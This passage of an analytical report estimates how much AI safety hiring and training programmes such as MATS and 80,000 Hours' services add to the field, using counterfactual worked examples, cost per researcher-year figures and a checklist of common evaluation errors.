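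*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 posts advertised by eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, covers a single day, and leaves out organisations without a public feed of vacancies and jobs that employers fill through people they know. But even if those four junior posts were filled and replaced by new ones every month, these organisations would advertise only about 50 a year.

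Employers told MATS that they were short of supervisors, which partly explains why junior researchers lack places. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, however much money is available. Organisations therefore look for recruits who need little supervision. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not get permission to expand.

Suppose the field has 600 juniors who are good enough to hire and 100 senior researchers who can each supervise four of them, so only 400 juniors get places. A programme that produces a 601st junior adds almost nothing unless she is clearly better than the weakest of the 400. Bringing in another senior researcher would add that person's work and four more junior places.

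Juniors could later become supervisors, which is a good reason to keep training some of them. But a 601st junior does not increase the number who get trained, because there are still only 400 places. Demand for juniors may also fall. Organisations told MATS they expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI takes over more of the work of running experiments. Experienced engineers were also getting much more out of AI tools, because they could tell when the code was badly designed.

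#### Where recruits are scarce

Żurek found the clearest shortages among experienced people: senior researchers, research managers, heads of operations and organisers who know the field well. Information security specialists and policy staff who understand the technology also seem to be in short supply. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and they leave promising projects unfunded because they don't have time to assess them.

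Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest shortage was now of generalists, such as programme managers and chiefs of staff, rather than researchers. Kairos had an incentive to say this because it was launching a residency for generalists, but the interviews and vacancies also support its claim.

Evidence of a shortage of founders is much weaker. Żurek suspects that the field could use more of them but found no solid data, and thinks there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. The whole review relies heavily on publications from a few organisations, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving, and Żurek had been involved in AI safety for only four months. It contains very little about hiring in policy organisations, which publish almost nothing on the subject.

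#### Why a crowded post can still be hard to fill

Job-seekers find talk of a shortage hard to believe. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, writes that every job posted on the 80,000 Hours board seems to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, which covers effective altruism jobs more broadly, mentions a woman who struggled to find another job after eight years at a leading organisation.

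Employers and job-seekers could both be describing the same vacancy. Żurek has heard that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Suppose two posts each have 300 applicants, but the first has six people the employer would be happy to hire and the second has none. A recruit would add little by taking the first post and a great deal by taking the second, but a programme would report one placement in either case.

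However, the employer's standard is partly a choice. An organisation with many strong applicants can hold out for someone better and still report a shortage. An employer may also value an extra employee very highly but have no place for one this year. According to 80,000 Hours, organisations that value their staff at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more don't simply hire faster because rapid growth makes a team harder to coordinate. New projects are usually advised to hire slowly for this reason, and 80,000 Hours received and followed that advice.

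All this suggests that one more junior technical recruit of ordinary quality adds much less than a full career's work, and perhaps close to nothing in the short run. A recruit who can already supervise others or run an organisation's operations may add more than one person's work. Programmes that bring in experienced professionals should therefore get more credit per placement than programmes that bring in students, as long as their recruits can do the jobs that would otherwise stay empty.

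### Recruits who create places

Some recruits may ease the shortage of places by creating more of them. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations, and in autumn 2026 MATS (2026) opened a track for founders and field-builders. If one fellow in ten starts an organisation that employs five other people, a cohort of 100 would create 60 places, including the founders' own, which would be enough for most of the cohort.

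This is the best argument for training more people than employers want to hire, but the 60 is an upper limit. Two alumni who found an organisation together both count towards the 10%, but they create only one set of jobs. New organisations also often close. Żurek guesses that a few dozen start in AI safety each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. The money might also have paid for jobs elsewhere, though this matters less when grantmakers have more money than they have time to spend.

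A new organisation needs experienced staff too. If it hires its senior researchers and head of operations from other safety organisations, it creates junior places but may reduce the number at those organisations. Also, some founders would have started something without the fellowship.

Recruits can create jobs for others without founding an organisation. Żurek points out that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. An extra grantmaker could fund projects that would otherwise have waited, and a research manager could take over enough supervision for a senior researcher to take on another junior. Counting each of these people as one career would miss most of what they added.

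### Asking employers

None of the 17 talent programmes audited in 2026 had published anything on whether employers could have filled the same jobs equally well. To find out, a programme has to ask employers, which takes more effort than asking its own alumni but need not take long.

An evaluator could get some evidence from hiring records, including how long each type of post takes to fill, the share of searches that end without a hire, and the number of finalists the employer would have been happy to appoint. Anyone could also save public job listings every week to see how long each stays up. A long vacancy can have causes other than a lack of candidates, such as slow managers or an employer that advertises permanently, so the evaluator should ask why each search failed.

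The most useful question is what the employer would have done if this person had not applied. The best time to ask is on the day of the offer, when the hiring manager still remembers the other finalists and has not yet worked with the new recruit. Suppose a programme asks about 20 placements and converts the answers into months of work over the next two years:

| What the employer would have done | Placements | Gain from each | Total gain |
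|---|---|---|---|
| **Hired a runner-up who is 80% as good** | 10 | 4.8 months | 48 months |
| **Searched again and hired someone equally good four months later** | 6 | 4 months | 24 months |
| **Left the post empty** | 4 | 24 months | 96 months |
| **All placements** | 20 | 8.4 months on average | 168 months |

The 20 recruits do 480 months of work, and 168 of those months (35%) would not otherwise have been worked in those posts. More than half of that gain comes from the four posts that would have stayed empty, so the evaluator should check those four answers most carefully. The 168-month figure leaves out the displacement chain. If the ten runners-up went on to fill empty posts elsewhere, the field gained more than 168 months, and the evaluator could learn where they went by making a second call a few months later. The figure also assumes that none of the recruits would have entered the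 field anyway.

80,000 Hours comes closest to doing this in practice. Its headhunting service gives hiring managers lists of people to consider. 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 15 cases between January and mid-2025 in which a search led to someone taking a role that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". In each case, the employer had not been considering the person, and the person had not applied by any other route.

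This is better evidence than most programmes have, but it doesn't quite support the claim. It shows that the employer would probably not have hired that person. The employer might still have hired somebody else, and 80,000 Hours did not report who the employer's next choice was.

These placements took little enough work that even a modest gain from each would justify it. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which they had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. A search used to take two to five hours, so each known placement took about 40 to 100 hours of work. Automation has since cut the human time to as little as five minutes for some searches.

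According to De Santis (2026), 80,000 Hours' service helped place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026. About half of the people hired for the roles it worked on had never been in its database of over 16,000 candidates. Employers evidently find many recruits by other means, which is a reason to doubt that most of these roles would have stayed empty without 80,000 Hours.

Employers can also estimate how much they depend on a particular source of candidates. For 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, staff surveyed 91 organisations about its job board, and 45 gave usable answers. About 21% of their top candidates had come through the board. If all top candidates were equally likely to be hired, and those from the board would not have found the vacancies elsewhere, closing the board would change who was hired for roughly one post in five, though most of those posts would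 still be filled by another finalist.

### Saving employers the trouble of searching

A selective programme can save an employer time even if the employer would have found someone equally good without it. Suppose an organisation spends 150 hours filling a role: ten minutes on each of 300 applications, two hours on each of 20 interviews, and 12 hours on each of five work trials. If it could instead spend 30 hours choosing among a few fellows whose mentors have watched them work for three months, it would save 120 hours, or three working weeks.

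Across 40 placements, the saving would be 4,800 hours, or between two and three years of one person's work. That is small compared with 40 careers, but an evaluator should add it separately, because it would be a gain even if all 40 people had been certain to enter the field. The hours are worth more when they belong to senior researchers, who could spend them supervising someone.

Employers seem to want help assessing candidates. Some whom MATS interviewed suggested replacing longer fellowships with four-week trials, which would produce less research but let MATS assess four or five times as many people. Others wanted more time with each candidate, because three months was often too short to tell who could work independently. Several wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, since ordinary academic references praise everyone.

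Searching through the programme still takes time, because staff have to read the applications and applicants have to write them. If each of the 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 spent five hours on the application, they spent 11,000 hours in total, more than twice the time employers save in this example. Much of that time comes from people outside the field, and some of them would otherwise have spent it applying directly for jobs. But the more fellowships each person applies to, the more of the employers' saved time is work shifted to applicants and programme staff.

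## A worked estimate from start to finish

This example uses an invented fellowship that has trained 100 people, none of whom had worked in AI safety before. All the inputs below are illustrative, though the response rate matches MATS's in 2024.

| Step | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Alumni who answer the survey** | 46% of 100 | 46 |
| **Respondents working in the field** | 80% of 46 | 37 |
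| **Non-respondents working in the field** | 50% of 54 (assumed) | 27 |
| **All alumni in the field** | 37 + 27 | 64 |
| **Alumni who would have come anyway** | 45%, the share of comparable near-miss applicants who got in | 45 |
| **Extra entrants** | 64 − 45 | 19 |
| **Extra entrants after replacement** | Half of 19 | About 10 |

The fellowship has added the equivalent of about ten people to the field, though it could truthfully advertise that 80% of the alumni who answered its survey work in AI safety.

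The evaluator has to guess how many of the 54 non-respondents are in the field. Assuming 80%, the same share as among respondents, would be too generous. According to an analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to reply, so the answers should be treated as an upper bound.

The last step assumes that half of the 19 posts would have been filled equally well anyway. This share should reflect the effect on the whole field, including the jobs that displaced candidates took next.

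### Adding earlier entry

Suppose the 45 people who would have come anyway start six months sooner because of the fellowship. That gives the field 45 × 0.5 = 22.5 researcher-years. To compare this with the gain from the 19 extra entrants, the evaluator also needs to know how long they will do useful work. If they do five years each, they add 95 researcher-years.

The same allowance for replacement applies to both, because someone who takes a job six months early may keep a runner-up out of it for that long.

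| Source of value | Before replacement | After replacement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra entry** | 95 | 47.5 | 81% |
| **Earlier entry** | 22.5 | 11.25 | 19% |
| **Total researcher-years** | 117.5 | 58.75 | 100% |

Earlier entry would be the larger source of value only if the extra entrants had less than about 14 months of useful work ahead of them.

This calculation assumes that none of the 19 would ever have entered the field otherwise. A near-miss comparison made 18 months after admission can't show whether some would have entered in year three. If half of the 19 would have entered two years later, the total falls from 59 researcher-years to about 45.

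### What each added year costs

Kidd gave the cost of each additional MATS fellow in 2026 as $40,800. At that price, 100 places cost $4.08 million, and each added researcher-year costs about $69,000. That is $64,000 for each alumnus in the field, $215,000 for each extra entrant, and $430,000 for each extra entrant after allowing for replacement. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher, without allowing for replacement.

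The $40,800 is a marginal cost, so it probably leaves out much of MATS's fixed spending. At the rates MATS advertised for autumn 2026, ten weeks of stipend and computing come to about $30,000 if a fellow uses the whole computing budget. That leaves roughly $11,000 for housing, meals, travel and any extra staff. If the average cost of a place were 50% higher than the marginal cost, each researcher-year would cost $104,000. Neither figure includes the time of mentors, who volunteer.

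The $69,000 recruitment cost per added year of research doesn't include the recruit's salary. If employing a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the total is about $269,000. A funder who compares only the $69,000 with a researcher's salary will therefore underestimate the cost of buying research through recruitment.

We can apply the same arithmetic to BlueDot Impact's 2022 course, using real headcounts of 20 people who probably wouldn't have entered the field otherwise and 85 who entered sooner. With the same invented figures for years of work, time saved and replacement, the course added 71 researcher-years at about £2,100 each. This is far cheaper than the fellowship, but there was no comparison group, and some of those alumni probably needed a fellowship afterwards, which somebody else paid for.

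### Which inputs matter most?

Suppose a funder will renew the fellowship's grant if an added researcher-year costs less than $100,000. The fellowship then has to add at least 41 researcher-years. The table changes one input at a time, and its last column gives the value of that input at which the funder should stop paying.

| Input | Central value | Range tried | Researcher-years added | Not worth funding if |
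|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Posts that would have been filled equally well** | 50% | 90% to 10% | 12 to 106 | Above 65% |
| **Non-respondents in the field** | 50% | 20% to 80% | 19 to 99 | Below 37% |
| **Useful years per extra entrant** | 5 | 2 to 10 | 30 to 106 | Below 3.1 |
| **Near-miss applicants in the field** | 45% | 60% to 30% | 25 to 93 | Above 53% |
| **Time saved for the other 45** | 6 months | 1 to 24 months | 49 to 93 | Never |
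| **Respondents in the field** | 80% | 70% to 90% | 46 to 69 | Below 65% |

The replacement rate changes the estimate most, by a factor of nine across its range. That result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, which are also guesses. If the replacement rate ranged only from 80% to 20%, it would matter about as much as the near-miss rate. But the wider range seems right, given how much replaceability differs between junior and senior posts.

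Which input to investigate first depends on how long it takes to check as well as how much it moves the answer. Looking up the 54 non-respondents online would take perhaps half an hour each, or 27 hours, and would replace the second most influential guess with something close to a fact. Looking up 100 near-miss applicants would take another 50 hours, and 20-minute calls to the employers of all 64 alumni in the field would take 21 hours. At $100 an hour, all this would cost about $10,000, or 0.25 per cent of the fellowship's spending.

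The employers' answers would still be opinions about what they might have done, so they would narrow the range for replacement but not settle it. Studying alumni can't tell us how many years of useful work remain before powerful AI arrives. This funder has no reason to pay for a better estimate of the time saved, because with the other inputs at their central values, the grant is worth renewing even if the fellowship saves nobody any time.

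Chance adds more uncertainty. With 100 people in each group, the 19-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, even if the evaluator traces everyone. The number of extra entrants could therefore be from 5 to 33, and the total from about 25 to 93 researcher-years. Pooling four rounds of the same size would halve the margin of error.

### A sceptic's version and an enthusiast's

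Someone who doubts the fellowship will usually doubt several inputs at once.

| | Sceptic | Central | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-respondents in the field** | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **Near-miss applicants in the field** | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| **Posts that would have been filled equally well** | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| **Useful years per extra entrant** | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| **Time saved for those who would have come anyway** | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
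| **Extra entrants before replacement** | 3 | 19 | 40 |
| **Researcher-years added** | 4 | 59 | 348 |
| **Cost of each** | $950,000 | $69,000 | $12,000 |

None of these inputs is extreme, yet the sceptic's and the enthusiast's totals differ about 80-fold. Both accept the survey result that 80% of respondents work in the field, but they disagree about all the inputs the survey did not measure.

Earlier entry provides more than half of the value in the sceptic's version and only 8% in the enthusiast's.

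The enthusiast could argue for a higher estimate, because some fellows will recruit others and the table doesn't count those recruits towards the fellowship's impact. The sceptic would reply that they might have come anyway too, and that another programme will probably claim credit for them.

A funder who can't decide between the versions should use a weighted average of all three rather than the central one alone. If the sceptic's and the enthusiast's versions each get a 25% chance of being right and the central version gets 50%, the average is 117 researcher-years, twice the central estimate. About three-quarters of that average comes from the enthusiast's version. The grant may still be a good bet, but the funder would be paying mostly for the chance that the enthusiast is right, and so has a reason to check the enthusiast's inputs first.

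### The Center for AI Safety's models of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) was an early public attempt at this kind of calculation, and anyone can check its code. It covers three events for people who already work in machine learning. One was a competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. The other two were a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

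The estimate uses the same unit as the Center's model of student programmes, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, or on something equally relevant to safety. The Center also discounts future years for the chance that the person will have left AI by then.

In a simple example from the paper, an event costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. Each researcher becomes 1% likely to work on adversarial robustness for the next 60 years, instead of on something irrelevant to safety. Each therefore adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, and the event adds 60, or 600 for every $1 million.

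The Center then replaced these simple assumptions with more realistic ones, a few at a time. The first four rows below give the estimated benefit in QARYs after each change.

| | Social event | Workshop | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual costs and numbers of participants** | 180 | 340 | 120 |
| **Adding participants' roles** | 400 | 710 | 45 |
| **Adding ability and relevance of topic** | 2,100 | 5,200 | 360 |
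| **Adding productivity, departures from AI and discounting** | 150 | 360 | 26 |
| **Total cost** | $5,200 | $110,000 | $65,000 |
| **Cost per participant** | About $15 | About $200 | About $300 |
| **QARYs per $1 million** | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

The social event came out nearly nine times as cost-effective as the workshop, mainly because it was cheap. The workshop did somewhat more for each participant (about 0.65 QARYs, compared with about 0.5 at the social), but it cost 13 times as much per head, largely because it gave out $100,000 in prizes. The competition did worst partly because it attracted many engineers. The model gives their work little weight, and the Center did not expect them to change topics afterwards. The social and the workshop attracted more professors, whose work gets far more weight.

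The model also assumes that a brief event has a small effect that lasts for years. The Center for AI Safety's attendance figure is a rough estimate of how many people stayed at the social for more than five minutes. Some of those people may have left after ten minutes, so half a QARY is a lot to expect from the evening.

#### What readers objected to

One reader found in the code that, in the model, the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257. The reader thought this 25% increase was surprisingly large for a social event. The code also seemed to divide the total effect by 400 attendees, although the model's estimated attendance was about 312, so the reader suspected that one of the two numbers was wrong.

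Another reader asked how the Center knew that anyone had changed topics. The modellers had asked people who had run the events what they thought participants worked on before and after, then multiplied the answers by the Center's judgement of how relevant each topic was. The reader replied that this might help the Center turn its intuitions into decisions, but gave everyone else little information beyond those intuitions.

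The modellers answered that the ranking of the events did not depend much on these beliefs, because the assumed effects on relevance differed only about twofold between events, while costs per participant differed about 20-fold. But the twofold difference was itself one of these beliefs. If workshops change people's research 100 times as much as socials do, the ranking reverses, and the reader saw no obvious reason to rule this out.

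The modellers were open about most of this. They called their inputs first-pass guesses and recommended that future studies compare participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group. They also showed that two plausible views about which topics matter could change the result by a factor of more than a thousand.

The case for holding a cheap social is fairly strong, as long as the social has some effect. In the model, paying a very able scientist to study trojans for a year yields 170 QARYs per $1 million, and the social would match that even if its effect were 170 times smaller than assumed. The estimate of 150 QARYs is much less secure. A funder with $1 million also can't buy 29,000 QARYs this way, because a conference has only so many people to invite. The Center expected socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

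The comparison with the scientist also shows how much a QARY can differ from an ordinary year of work. In the model, one scientist working for one year produces 84 QARYs, which puzzled several readers. The model assumes that this scientist is ten times as able as average and that trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, and adjustments for time and productivity reduce that to 84. The invented fellowship adds about 14 researcher-years per $1 million, but comparing that with the Center's 170 QARYs would be meaningless because the fellowship's researcher-years aren't weighted in this way.

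### A checklist for judging a programme's claim

Units can be misleading even when a programme publishes its full costs. Future Academy spent $229,726, including salaries, or about $11,000 per fellow. It estimated a cost of about $10,000 for each "counterfactual expected career contribution". This unit is a score. If a fellow's expected contribution rises from 2 points to 10 and the programme gets a tenth of the credit, that fellow counts as 0.8. Reading the unit as a whole career would imply that the programme added more careers than it had fellows.

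Past averages are also easy to misread as a forecast of what the next grant will achieve. Giving What We Can (GWWC) asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation* warns that its headline multiplier measures average past results, not future or marginal returns.

| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Treating placements as impact** | A placement rate with nothing to compare it with | Follow near-miss applicants from the same round |
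| **Ignoring people who did not reply** | A percentage with no response rate | Look up the missing alumni, and give a range for any who remain |
| **Counting people who were already in the field** | No record of what participants did before | Publish their jobs and plans at the time they applied |
| **Mixing up extra and earlier entry** | One comparison at a single date | Record the month in which each person started, in both groups |
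| **Ignoring replacement** | Every job counts as a full addition | Ask employers on the day of the offer what they would otherwise have done |
| **Claiming the same person twice** | Alumni who also appear in other programmes' totals | Match records, and estimate the programmes' joint impact |
| **Using the average to justify expansion** | Past results multiplied by a larger budget | Estimate the effect on the last people admitted, and the cost of adding them |
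| **Leaving out costs** | A cost per recruit that covers only stipends | Add staff, mentors' time and any later training the recruit needed |
| **Using a unit that hides its weights** | "Impactful roles", "career contributions" or QARYs with no conversion | Give plain headcounts and researcher-years as well |
| **Giving one number** | No range, and no list of assumptions | Publish the inputs, and show which of them would reverse the decision |
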